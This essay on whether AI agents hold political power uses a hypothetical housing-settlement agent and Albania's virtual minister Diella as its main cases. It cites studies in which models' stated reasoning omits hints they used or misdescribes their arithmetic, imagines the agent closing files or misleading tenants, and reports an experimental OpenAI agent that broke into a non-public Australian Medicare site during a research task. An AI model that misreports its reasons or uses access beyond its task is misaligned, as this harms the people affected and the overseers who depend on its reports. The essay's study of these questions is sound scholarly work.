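The housing agent can do some of what answerability involves: it can explain an offer and correct the figure when somebody points out a mistake. But suppose an elderly man complains that the agent puts handwritten applications last, and the agent agrees that this is unfair and moves his to the front. Unless something records that exchange and feeds it into later ones, the agent will put another handwritten application last the next morning. If a person did this, we would suspect that their apology was insincere.

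The reasons an AI agent gives for an action may not be the ones it acted on. Two 2025 studies from Anthropic, an AI company, count against assuming that they are. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traces how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the standard school method.

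In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. If the housing agent behaved the same way, a stray note in a tenant's file saying that she "seems dishonest" might lower her settlement without appearing in the agent's explanation.

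A third study from 2025, *Self-Interpretability* by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, is more encouraging. The researchers trained two models to choose between options such as flats or holidays by giving each feature, such as natural light or quiet, a particular weight. The weights were random, and the training examples never stated them. When asked how much each feature had mattered, the models gave answers that matched the weights reasonably well. Training the models to report such weights made their reports more accurate, including about choices they hadn't practised on.

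These models are all old by late-2026 standards, so we can't tell from the figures how often a current agent misreports its reasons. The studies suggest that a model's explanation sometimes describes what influenced its behavior and sometimes only what would usually influence a person's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote notes that matched their conduct, but they wrote them before acting, whereas a tenant who complains gets an explanation afterwards.

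People also misreport their reasons, so few of us would be answerable if answerability required accurate self-knowledge. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position when explaining their choice, and many praised its quality.

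Institutions have partly solved this problem by treating an official's reasons as commitments. In *Ermakov*, an English case from the 1990s, a council refused to house a homeless family and gave its reason in a letter. When the family went to court, the housing officer gave a different reason. The Court of Appeal wouldn't let the council replace the reason in its letter and overturned the decision. The judges could hold the council to what it had written without knowing what the officer had actually thought.

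The housing office could treat its agent's explanations in the same way. If the agent cites a fall in the tenant's income, the office can rerun the case without the fall to see whether the offer changes, and check whether other tenants with the same fall get the same offer. An explanation that passes both tests gives the tenant something she can contest, even if nobody knows whether the agent endorses it as a reason. But the office does the checking and holds the agent to the result. So far, an AI agent seems answerable only with a good deal of help, but what it lacks in answerability would not stop it from leaving a tenant's file at the bottom of the queue.

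### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a software program called Diella would be a minister in his new cabinet. Diella had been an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, since January. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption.

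The decree that appointed Rama was more modest. Article 2 gives him "responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the AI ministry, as translated in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet repeats this beside Rama's name and has no separate entry for Diella. The state therefore made Rama responsible for Diella before it was clear what Diella would do.

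That month Rama played parliament a video in which the avatar asked members to judge it "not by my origin, but by my function". A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister has to be accountable to citizens, which no algorithm can be. Rama has since played down the role, saying "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" in Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*.

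Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It held that the passages concerned only the prime minister, and so weren't general rules that it could review in this way. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently. They added that using a technological tool can't create, extend or transfer legal authority, and that the official or body with the authority remains accountable for every act performed through AI. Two judges dissented and thought the passages unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

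For legal authority, the argument from responsibility may well be right. A constitution can restrict authority to those who can answer for its use. Rama said at the United Nations in September 2026 that behind every decision with public effects there must remain a legal mandate, a human institution and "a name that can be called to answer" (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). But this is a demand about how states ought to be organised, and nobody would need to make it if things that can't answer for their decisions could never hold power.

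Suppose Diella ranked the bids for a new road, and officials signed the contract with the top bidder without reading the other bids. A better bidder could lose the contract because of the ranking. The outcome would depend on how Diella ranked the bids even though, as the court holds, Diella would have no authority and the officials would have to answer for the award.

There is little sign that Diella has such a role yet. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that a year after the announcement, Diella's part in tenders was still unclear and the head of the procurement agency described it as still in development. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that anti-corruption prosecutors have investigated 19 procurements, worth up to about €59 million in total, at the state agency that built Diella.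 The prosecutors allege that the bribes included wine boxes full of cash. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* notes that Diella's own development isn't among the suspect contracts and that no court has convicted anyone. If the allegations are true, contractors bribed people at the agency, and Barry's remark about the CIA would lead us to look for power there rather than in the avatar.

In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This could expose a bad ranking even if neither system can explain it, but a bidder will still need an official who must hear her complaint and can reverse the award.

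## Being able to act otherwise

Lukes holds officials responsible for the lack of decent homes because they could have acted otherwise. Someone can have that ability without being answerable. The two-year-old queen can't give reasons for screaming, but she could presumably have sulked instead. So perhaps holders of power must be able to act otherwise, even if they don't have to answer for what they do.

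In the dialogue between Hayward and Lukes, Lukes says that agents have power only over what they can either do or leave undone. Agents who can't act otherwise are powerless and merely "transmit the dictates" of the structures that constrain them. In this debate, structures are the rules, roles and combined effects of many people's acts that limit what people can do without any one agent directing them. If the housing agent can only pass on other people's choices, it is part of the structure and has no power of its own.

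### Two-way powers

Aristotle observed in the *Metaphysics* that heat can only make things hot, whereas a doctor can use her knowledge of medicine to make a patient well or ill. Anthony Kenny, from whom Lukes took the distinction between a power, its exercise and its vehicle, uses the term "two-way powers" for abilities that their holder can use or not use. Dry wood burns when fire touches it if nothing interferes, but a woman who speaks French can sit beside a lost Parisian and say nothing.

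Aristotle's doctor can produce opposite results, while Kenny's French speaker can use her ability or refrain. Philosophers still disagree about which of these abilities distinguishes agents, and the housing agent may have only the first. It can recommend £800 or £1,200, but it starts work whenever an application arrives and may have no way to decline. This doesn't seem to matter for political power, because an official who has to see everyone in the queue still has power over them if she can decide what they get.

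Lukes allows for unused power, inaction and unintended effects, but he attributes power only to agents, however much other things affect people. Dowding, his opponent in the dispute about luck, agrees. Lukes and Haglund report that Dowding considers talk of the power of structures either redundant or misleading.

The dialogue takes its title, *Nobody to Shoot?*, from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A farmer threatens to shoot a tractor driver who is about to flatten his house. The driver replies that he will lose his job if he refuses, and that another man will soon be driving the tractor anyway. The driver can still refuse, even if he would lose his job, so he has a two-way power over what he does. But if another driver would flatten the house the same afternoon, he has no power over whether it is standing by evening. The housing agent could be in the same position if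 it were free to recommend any figure, but the office's payment system then cut every settlement to £1,200.

### Why Pettit's dominators must be agents

Philip Pettit, who with List set out conditions for holding an agent responsible, belongs to the republican tradition, named after the Roman republic. It holds that a slave is unfree even if his master never gives an order, because the slave can do as he likes only while his master allows it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one party dominates another's choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. His modern example is an employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time.

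In Pettit's sense, interfering with a person means removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of her options, or credibly threatening to do so. The housing agent could do all of these things. Closing a tenant's file would remove her option of claiming. Delaying the money of anyone who complained would replace the option of complaining with that of complaining and being paid late. The agent misrepresented the options of the tenant with the young child when it left out what she could claim.

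Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate. *Domination* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2025) quotes his ally Frank Lovett's version, "to be dominated is to have a master". Diseases and bad weather restrict us too, but we have no complaint against them. *Domination* points out that this doesn't show that every dominator is an agent, because people create laws and markets, unlike the weather.

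Another reason for the restriction is that any hundred strangers could gang up on someone, so if merely possible groups could dominate, everybody would always have countless masters. Pettit replies that an existing agent that can interfere with you is different from one that could merely come to exist. In a café full of hostile racists, the customers already dominate an unwelcome visitor if each knows that the others would back him in telling the visitor to leave. A hundred strangers with no such understanding don't dominate anyone.

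Pettit's restriction excludes markets but doesn't obviously exclude software. He defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Some agents make new plans as circumstances change, like a local council that looks for ways to reduce dangers to the public. Others choose from ready-made plans, like lifeguards with one drill for cramp and another for a swimmer swept out to sea. Pettit says even the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. The housing agent could therefore dominate tenants even if it only chose from a fixed list of responses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly offers an account of AI agency that doesn't require humanlike mental states.

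Pettit adds that dominators must be aware of their means of interfering, because someone who doesn't know she has them isn't, strictly, able to interfere. The housing agent may not meet this condition. Suppose it reads a list of its tools at the start of each case, and the list leaves out the command for closing files. Its account has permission to close files, but the agent has no representation of the command. On Pettit's view, the agent doesn't yet have this power over tenants' files, though it could gain it, perhaps by coming across the command while looking for something else. If the command is on the list, the agent may already have the power. Pettit's definition suggests that representing the command would be enough awareness, though the dominators he describes are all people or groups of people.

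### Housing markets without a culprit

Hayward thinks we will misunderstand the shortage of decent homes if we look only for agents. In her dialogue with Lukes, she describes how industry left America's older cities during the twentieth century and many white middle-class families moved to the suburbs to protect their savings and get good public services for low taxes. Their departure cut the cities' tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed homes. Most people would blame a landlord who turned a black family away, but not a couple who moved to a suburb.

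For Hayward, the resulting constraints still belong to the study of power, because they are social in origin and people can remedy them. For example, a state could change the laws that let each suburb decide what to build and spend its taxes only on its own residents.

Lukes might answer that structures don't determine what anyone does, since some poor families do find good homes. Hayward replies that people who dominate others don't determine what those others do either. A black family turned away by a landlord who discriminates can still look elsewhere or campaign for a new law. If limiting the family's options is enough for the landlord to have power, it seems arbitrary to require more of a zoning law that bans blocks of flats.

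Hayward's history of the Federal Housing Administration, a US agency that insured home loans, shows how particular people's actions can create a structure. The agency guaranteed loans to white families on condition that they bought in racially exclusive neighbourhoods. Until the early 1960s it insured the mortgages on almost a third of new housing, but less than 2% of these mortgages went to African Americans. Anyone looking for the powerful at that time could have pointed to the officials who ran the programme. By 2008, when Hayward was writing, no government agency discriminated in home lending. But white families now owned valuable property in exclusive suburbs and had an interest in protecting its value, and their ordinary decisions kept the old pattern of racial exclusion going.

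Hayward still thinks people are responsible. She takes the idea of shared political responsibility from the political theorist Iris Young, who applied it even where nobody can trace each person's contribution. In an earlier article, *On power and responsibility* (2006), Hayward argues that those who helped to produce a relation of domination are obliged to try to understand it and change it. She also proposes that such relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help shape them.

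### New Orleans and the excuse of the system

Lukes accepts that structures can contribute to domination and that the causes of a housing shortage may be mostly structural. But he doesn't see why we have to call a constraint a power in order to study, condemn or change it. He also points out that Hayward's remedies rely on agents, since somebody has to rewrite the zoning laws. Officials who could help rewrite them have power to that extent, even if they did nothing to cause the shortage.

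Lukes's main worry is that powerful people escape responsibility by blaming the system. His example is New Orleans two years after Hurricane Katrina flooded it in 2005. Rents had nearly doubled. The federal emergency agency was closing the trailer camps where survivors lived, and its spokesman said that finding somewhere suitable was "the individual's responsibility". The city's housing authority had approved the demolition of 4,000 damaged public homes, and many former residents would not be able to afford the replacements. Lukes thinks it is clearly appropriate to explain the shortage of affordable housing by power, because identifiable officials could have acted otherwise.

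During the flood, Pentagon officials hesitated to send troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first to respond. Lukes contrasts the Pentagon officials with Warren Evans, a Michigan sheriff who ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests before sending food and rescuers. The comparison is weak, because sending food to a disaster is easier than sending combat troops into an American city. A remark by Rumsfeld's assistant Paul McHale is better evidence that the Pentagon could have acted. McHale asked whether it could physically have moved the troops in without the governor's consent, answered "Yes", and then asked whether anyone would have wanted that on their conscience. His second question gave a reason for not acting, which he would not have needed if the Pentagon had been unable to act.

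Lukes concludes that the boundary between power and structure is a matter of judgement, and that people will dispute it. *Time* magazine called the disaster a "system failure" on its cover, a description that spreads responsibility so widely that nobody in particular is responsible.

Hayward concedes that her view could provide an excuse, but thinks that Lukes's view could too. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended the division of American cities into many small municipalities, on the grounds that people could move to whichever offered the services they preferred. On Lukes's view, a modern follower of Tiebout could say that no one is responsible for the inequalities between these places, so there is no domination. Both theorists seem right about the other's view, so the risk of providing excuses isn't a reason to prefer either one.

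The history of the housing agency is harder for Lukes to explain. He can say that its officials exercised a power whose effects outlived them, and that anyone who could now undo those effects has power today. This works as long as some person, or some group that could realistically form, can undo them. Otherwise he has to say that families are living with the results of other people's decisions but that nobody now has power over those families. The housing agent raises a similar problem if its designers' decisions still determine its recommendations after the designers have moved to other jobs.

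### Chance, reasons and refusal

Whether the agent is more like an official or a zoning law depends on what "could have acted otherwise" means for software. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Given the same file, the agent might therefore recommend £800 for a tenant on one run and £1,200 on the next. In one sense it could have acted otherwise, but a die could also have landed differently. If this were the right sense, an official could give the agent power by turning up the randomness and take it away by turning it down, even if the agent handled almost every case as before.

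More relevantly, the agent's recommendation depends on the considerations in the file. If the tenant loses her job, the agent recommends a higher figure. Fire also behaves differently in different conditions, but it doesn't burn wet wood because the water prevents it. Nothing prevents the agent from recommending the higher figure for a tenant who still has her job. The command to do so would work, but the agent selects a different one.

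Refusing an instruction seems to be still better evidence, since the agent isn't transmitting what its user tells it, though it may be transmitting its training. An agent that refuses every request containing the word "evict" is as rigid as one that obeys every request. Suppose an official tells the agent to leave all handwritten applications until last. The agent refuses because elderly tenants would wait too long, but agrees when she explains that a colleague will deal with those applications by hand that day. This agent can refuse or comply, and which it does depends on a reason.

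A sceptic will rightly say that training also fixed how the agent responds to reasons, but something similar happens to people. When the Church told Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett took this to show that an act can be free even if the person couldn't have done anything else. On List's reading, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. If so, an agent whose training makes it very unlikely to close a file may still be able to close it. But training can also remove an option altogether, so that nothing in any realistic case would lead the agent to choose it.

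The agent's training still differs from Luther's upbringing, because the company chose the agent's dispositions for its own purposes and can change them next month. This gives the company a great deal of power over the agent. But a cult leader can have similar power over a follower, and if the follower is a judge, what happens to the people in her court still depends on which option she selects.

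### The argument that AI can have free will

List defends the more general claim that AI systems can have free will. He thinks free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. A competent adult signing a contract normally has all three, but a sleepwalker doesn't. His case for intentional agency rests on a functional view of beliefs and desires.

His case for alternatives starts from how we explain what agents do. To explain why someone voted for one party, a political scientist assumes that she could have voted for others, compared them and chose one. So if the best explanation of an AI system's behaviour treats it as an agent, we have already assumed that it has options. But such an explanation requires only that the agent believes it has options. Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see, and gladly stays to talk.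 We can explain why he stays by saying that he thinks he could leave and prefers not to, even though he couldn't have left. In the same way, the housing agent could weigh £1,200 against £2,000 although the database rejects anything over £1,200. The office has to test the commands to find out what the agent can do.

Causal control means that an agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. In List's example, he raises his arm to vote yes in a committee. He wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and given that intention he would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances, whatever the exact state of his brain. The housing agent has this kind of control if it recommends settlements because it aims to end cases, would not recommend them without that aim, and would still recommend them if the same letters arrived in a different order.

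The most obvious objection is that computers are deterministic, so each state of the machine fixes the next. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of philosophers thought free will compatible with determinism, but he requires real alternatives, so he needs his own argument. He distinguishes levels of description. "The agent has read the file and wants to end the case" is true of a vast number of detailed states of the computer. Some of these may lead to £800 and others to £1,200, so both are possible given only the agent's beliefs and goals, though only one is possible given the computer's full state.

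Even a die has alternatives of this kind. "Someone has thrown the die" leaves six results open, even if the exact movement of her hand has fixed which one will come up. List can rightly reply that a die doesn't meet his other two conditions, agency and control, but then his argument depends mostly on those two. This may not matter for political power. The tenant needs to know whether her money depends on what the agent selects. Whether physics had settled that selection in advance makes no more difference to her than it would with a human official.

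Another objection is that List's conditions would count chess computers as having free will, since they compare moves and pick the best. He answers that we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as an agent explains it better than treating it as a mechanism, and that we can explain a simple chess program well as a mechanism. He thinks a system too complex for anyone to explain that way may have free will. This seems to make free will depend partly on how good engineers are at explaining systems. If they later found a simple mechanical explanation of the housing agent, it would be odd to say that the agent had lost an ability, since it would treat every file exactly as before.

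The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems act only when people prompt them, so we should see them as partners in actions that humans start and manage. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is merely dormant. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody specified in advance. The housing agent is closer to the drone than to a chatbot, because it can follow one case for weeks.

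List doesn't think free will requires consciousness, and he thinks moral responsibility requires more than free will. Animals may be able to choose between options without understanding that one of them is wrong. Lukes doesn't distinguish free will from responsibility in this way when he says that agents who can make a difference can "thus be held accountable". An AI agent could have a two-way power and still not be responsible for using it. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes a similar approach to future AI systems. It states widely accepted criteria of free agency in functional terms and counts any system that met them as a genuine agent.

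By these standards, which side of Lukes's line the housing agent falls on depends on the outcome. If the scheme fixes the payment for a family of four at £1,600 and the agent only looks it up, the agent transmits the city's rule. If the agent decides which files an official sees, and would decide differently if it had different reasons, it has a two-way power over which files are seen. The same is true of human officials. A clerk may have no say over the rate of a benefit but considerable say over whose claim she deals with first.

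### Whether AI systems can dominate

Writers in the republican tradition have begun to ask whether AI systems dominate people. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of freedom, in which the doors must be open and there must be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" while facing little or no consequence. An AI agent that decides which applications reach an official closely resembles a doorkeeper, but the image doesn't settle whether the doorkeeper is the software or whoever runs it.

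Jonne Maas has given both answers. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), she argues that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account because regulation is ineffective. She concludes that the AI dominates the person subject to it. In her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), however, she defines domination as living under an agent's uncontrolled power and attributes that power to the people who develop and deploy AI systems.

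The dissertation's answer is easier to defend on Pettit's terms. Lack of accountability alone doesn't make something a dominator, since a dam that no one inspects may threaten a valley without dominating anyone in it. To show that the AI dominates, we must also show that it is an agent in Pettit's sense, as some AI systems may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms assign work and cut the hours of people who miss the algorithms' targets. It presents this as a case that resembles having a master, although no agent is the master. But if the algorithm tracks how fast people work and adjusts their tasks to keep output up in varying conditions, it seems to fit Pettit's description of an agent with ready-made plans, in which case the workers would have a master.

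Republicans usually respond to domination by giving people ways to monitor, contest and override those with power over them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) doubts that this would work against an AI system far more capable than any human being. Central banks can be independent without dominating people partly because legislators can change their mandates. If an AI system dominates people because nobody can follow or effectively challenge what it does, reforming the institutions around it doesn't remove the cause of the domination. The housing agent is very different because an official can revoke its permissions in a minute, but she has to know about a problem before she can act on it.

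### If the agent is only structure

Suppose the housing agent has no two-way power, and leaves handwritten applications until last only because its training and the office's rules allow nothing else. Lukes would say that it has no power over the elderly tenants who wait. He would look for people who could shorten the wait, and he might have trouble finding them. The contract could forbid the office to alter the software for five years. The company may sell the same product to two hundred cities and refuse to change it for one, and the councillors may have no money to pay for sorting by hand. Each could give the same answer as the man on the tractor. Lukes would ask whether they could realistically make a difference together, and two hundred cities threatening to cancel their contracts probably could. But if no such alliance is feasible, he has to say that nobody has power over the delay.

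Hayward would still see a power relation to criticise, because people created the arrangement and could change it. She would ask what part the tenants have in shaping it. If tenants helped to choose the rules for sorting applications, the scheme would be more legitimate than one whose rules only the company knew, even if the queue moved no faster. Designers, officials and councillors would share a responsibility to find out why elderly people wait for months and to work together to stop it. The agent would not share that responsibility, just as a zoning law is not responsible for a shortage of flats.

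## How each concept divides power between an AI agent and its designers

If the housing agent has power over tenants, the people who trained it don't necessarily have any less. We tend to assume that an outcome has one controller, so we must subtract any power we credit to the software from the company's. An example in Dahl's 1957 paper tests that assumption well.

### The president and the head of sales

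Dahl uses the example of the XYZ Corporation to show why the order of events matters when asking who runs an organization. Whenever the president announces a new policy, the top officials comply at once, but it later emerges that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first. Dahl adds that if we knew when each Soviet leader had revealed his position on various issues, we could work out a great deal about who was running the Soviet Union.

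In the XYZ Corporation, the head of sales makes her proposals before the president's announcement, which suggests that he doesn't control what she proposes. He may still have power over the other officials, who comply after his announcement. The order of events can't settle this, because it depends on what they would have done without the announcement. His M over them is high if they would have ignored a memo from the sales department, but his announcement makes no difference if they would have followed the memo anyway.

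The head of sales also has power over the officials if the president usually announces what she proposes and wouldn't have thought of it himself. So she and the president can both have power over the same response, and she has hers through him.

The housing agent is like the president, because applicants hear from it, and its designers are like the head of sales. But the designers give instructions, whereas the head of sales only makes proposals, so we might expect the agent to have less say than the president. How much less depends on how much the agent's behavior changes when its instructions change.

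### Multiplying along the chain

Applicants accept a settlement 60% of the time if the agent recommends it and 25% of the time if it doesn't, which makes the agent's M 0.35. If r is the share of cases in which it recommends a settlement, then overall

P(accept) = 0.60r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.35r

Suppose new instructions raise r from 10% to 90%. Acceptances rise from 28.5% to 56.5%, so the designers' M over applicants is 0.28. This is their effect on the agent times the agent's effect on applicants (0.80 × 0.35). If the same instructions raise r only from 35% to 55%, acceptances rise from 37.25% to 44.25%, and the designers' M is 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07.

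The calculation assumes that the designers affect applicants only through the recommendation, which would be false if the new instructions also told the agent to mention eviction in every message. It also assumes that applicants respond to a recommendation the same way no matter how common recommendations are, but applicants who learn that the agent recommends a settlement to nearly everyone may take its advice less seriously. If the acceptance rate after a recommendation fell to 45% under the new instructions, the overall acceptance rate would be 43%, and the designers' M would be 0.145 instead of 0.28.

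In a simple chain like this, the designers' M can never be higher than the agent's. Even if they controlled the agent completely and could move its recommendation rate from 0 to 100%, they would only match its 0.35. But M describes only one kind of response by one applicant. Dahl treats the number of people affected as a separate factor when comparing two holders of power, and one set of instructions from the designers may reach tenants in two hundred cities.

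Each value of M applies to a particular act, so a low M doesn't show that the designers are weak either. Designers who get an M of only 0.07 by rewriting the instructions might get 0.28 by retraining the agent.

The housing office also has its own M, because it decides whether to use the agent. If the agent recommends settlements in 90% of cases, and the office would otherwise have sent the same offers without recommendations, using the agent raises acceptances from 25% to 56.5%. The office's M is therefore 0.315.

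The three figures for the agent, the office and the designers (0.35, 0.315 and 0.28) add up to 0.945, but a recommendation raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.35, so they can't be shares of a single quantity. Each comes from comparing what happens with a different alternative: the agent staying silent, the office not using it, or the designers leaving the old instructions in place. Similarly, if a bank vault opens only when three managers have all turned their keys, each manager has an M of 1 over the vault once the other two have turned theirs, but the total of 3 doesn't measure anything. Dahl's measure therefore can't be used to work out what percentage of the power belongs to the software.

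### What the designers can still do

On Morriss's account, the designers have power as long as they can retrain the agent or withdraw it from sale, even if they have never changed its instructions. The office can't retrain the agent, but it can revoke the agent's permissions, send every file to an official or stop using it.

The agent and its designers can bring about different results. The designers can make elderly tenants in general wait longer, but they may have no way to delay one particular tenant they have never heard of. The agent can delay her by leaving her file in the queue. An official who opens the file can end her delay but can't change how the agent sorts everyone else's files. The agent and the official can also hold power over the same outcome, since either could get her claim settled this afternoon.

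The designers' ability to correct the agent is of little use to a tenant if the designers don't notice a problem in time. Suppose a fault makes the agent offer tenants half of what the scheme allows, and tenants sign binding settlements within a day or two. The company checks a sample of cases on the first of each month. If the fault appears on the second, and the agent settles forty claims each working day, about eight hundred tenants will have signed before the next check. Throughout that month the designers have the ability to correct the agent, since they know how to fix such a fault and have the computers to do it, but they lack the ableness because they haven't noticed the fault.

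A company's ableness may fall as its systems improve. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Her organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, so she has a reason to stress the difficulty. If she is right, a company could keep every tool for changing an agent but become less able to use those tools when they would help.

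The power that the designers lose in this way doesn't automatically pass to the agent, just as forgetting the combination of a safe doesn't enable anyone else to open it. The agent gains power only where somebody would otherwise have stopped it. If the office would have caught the agent after it wrongly closed forty files but now never checks, the agent can close all thousand files.

### Who could have found out

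Lukes assigns power over an outcome to whoever could have made a difference to it and could have discovered what they were doing. For the delay to handwritten applications, that points to the designers and the office. The designers could have tried the agent on a few hundred handwritten forms before selling it, and the office could have compared the waiting times of tenants who type with those of tenants who don't. The agent reads one file at a time, so it can't discover that elderly people are waiting for months unless somebody gives it the waiting times.

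In the dialogue by Hayward and Lukes, Lukes also counts officials as powerful if they could help remedy a problem they did nothing to cause. A housing director who started last week therefore has power over a delay that began three years ago. This is plausible as a claim about what she can do next, but less plausible if it means that she exercised power over tenants who gave up and moved away before she arrived.

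The office and the company may also hold power jointly. The office knows which tenants have been waiting, and the company knows how to retrain the agent, so together they may be able to end the delay even if neither could alone.

This approach usually attributes power to designers and deployers, but it can sometimes attribute power to the agent too. Suppose the agent can see the date of each application, notice that the oldest ones are handwritten, and move them to the front. It could then have acted otherwise and found out the effect of its actions. Lukes writes of "human agents, whether individuals or collectivities", so he might still exclude the agent. But he was distinguishing people from structures, not arguing against software that meets the same two conditions.

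The following table gives the results for the housing office.

| Concept | The agent | The designers | The deployer | Can several hold power over one outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | M of 0.35, by recommending a settlement | M of 0.28 or 0.07, by changing the instructions, depending on how far the agent's conduct changes | M of 0.315, by using an agent that recommends settlements in 90% of cases | Yes, and their figures are not shares of a total |
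| Morriss | Can settle a particular claim or leave it in the queue | Can change how the agent treats all claims, if they notice a problem and act in time | Can overrule the agent, revoke its permissions or stop using it | Yes, if each can bring the outcome about |
| Lukes | Has power where it could have chosen differently and discovered the effect on tenants, which may be seldom | Have power over effects they could have tested for and prevented | Has power over effects it could have seen in its own records and put right | Yes, separately or jointly |

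### Instruments of power and holders of it

Some writers think AI agents hold no power. In their view, people hold power and use AI systems to exercise it, just as a traffic authority uses a traffic light. The philosopher Seth Lazar often writes in this way. His abstract, reproduced in MINT Research's *Chapter on AI and Power in Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, describes AI systems as "being used by some to exercise power over others". He concludes that we must ask how power is used and by whom, as well as what it is used for.

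*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024), a revised version of that chapter, applies the idea to public services. When an organisation uses AI to help it allocate housing, the organisation exercises power over the people who do or don't benefit. Lazar also thinks a system may exercise power itself if it has learned its own rules and works too fast, and on too many cases, for its designers and deployers to control it effectively. He thinks a system that only applies rules somebody programmed may be a mere tool.

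Lazar's rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. A need not be conscious or a moral agent. He regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users.

The housing agent can affect tenants substantially, and it can do otherwise where it has a real choice about a file. It is harder to say whether the office has effective control over it. An official can revoke its permissions in a minute, but she can't predict which files it will leave until last, and she sees only the files it sends her.

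Lazar says that a system which meets all three conditions very likely has power. He doesn't say that a holder of power must be free of anyone else's control, and it would be a mistake to turn the third condition into a requirement. A prison guard may be firmly under his governor's control and still decide whether a prisoner gets a blanket. Control also comes in degrees. The designers' instructions might change the agent's recommendation rate by 80 percentage points or by 20, and no point between these figures is obviously where power would pass from the company to the agent. The agent's M over applicants is 0.35 in both cases.

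One of Lazar's examples suggests that a company and its system can both have power. He says that when OpenAI and other companies train models to refuse certain requests, such as for images that use a celebrity's face, they are using the models to govern users. The company makes the rule. But if a woman asks for a picture of her cousin, who looks like a film star, whether she gets it depends on how the model applies the rule, so she is subject to both the company's power and the model's.

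Lazar adds that power is more troubling when it is concentrated, meaning that one party has it over many people. The designers' power is more concentrated than that of any one copy of the agent, although the copy has more effect on each tenant whose file it handles. Suppose two hundred cities each use a separate copy for five thousand applicants a year. One copy would add 0.35 × 5,000 = 1,750 acceptances by recommending settlements to all of its applicants instead of none. The designers, with an M of 0.07, would add 0.07 × 1,000,000 = 70,000 acceptances across all the cities.

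Lazar opens his chapter with the philosopher John Dewey's 1926 remark that a tool can become a master, not because it has a will but "because man has not". In other words, people may lose control of a tool by failing to exercise that control, even if the tool has no aims of its own.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running for training and evaluation obtained non-public files from an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

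IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model was experimental and ran without all the safeguards in the company's public products. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. The company has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

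OpenAI both designed the agent and put it to work, but the company learned what had happened much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released in parliament on 23 November. The agent got into the site early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

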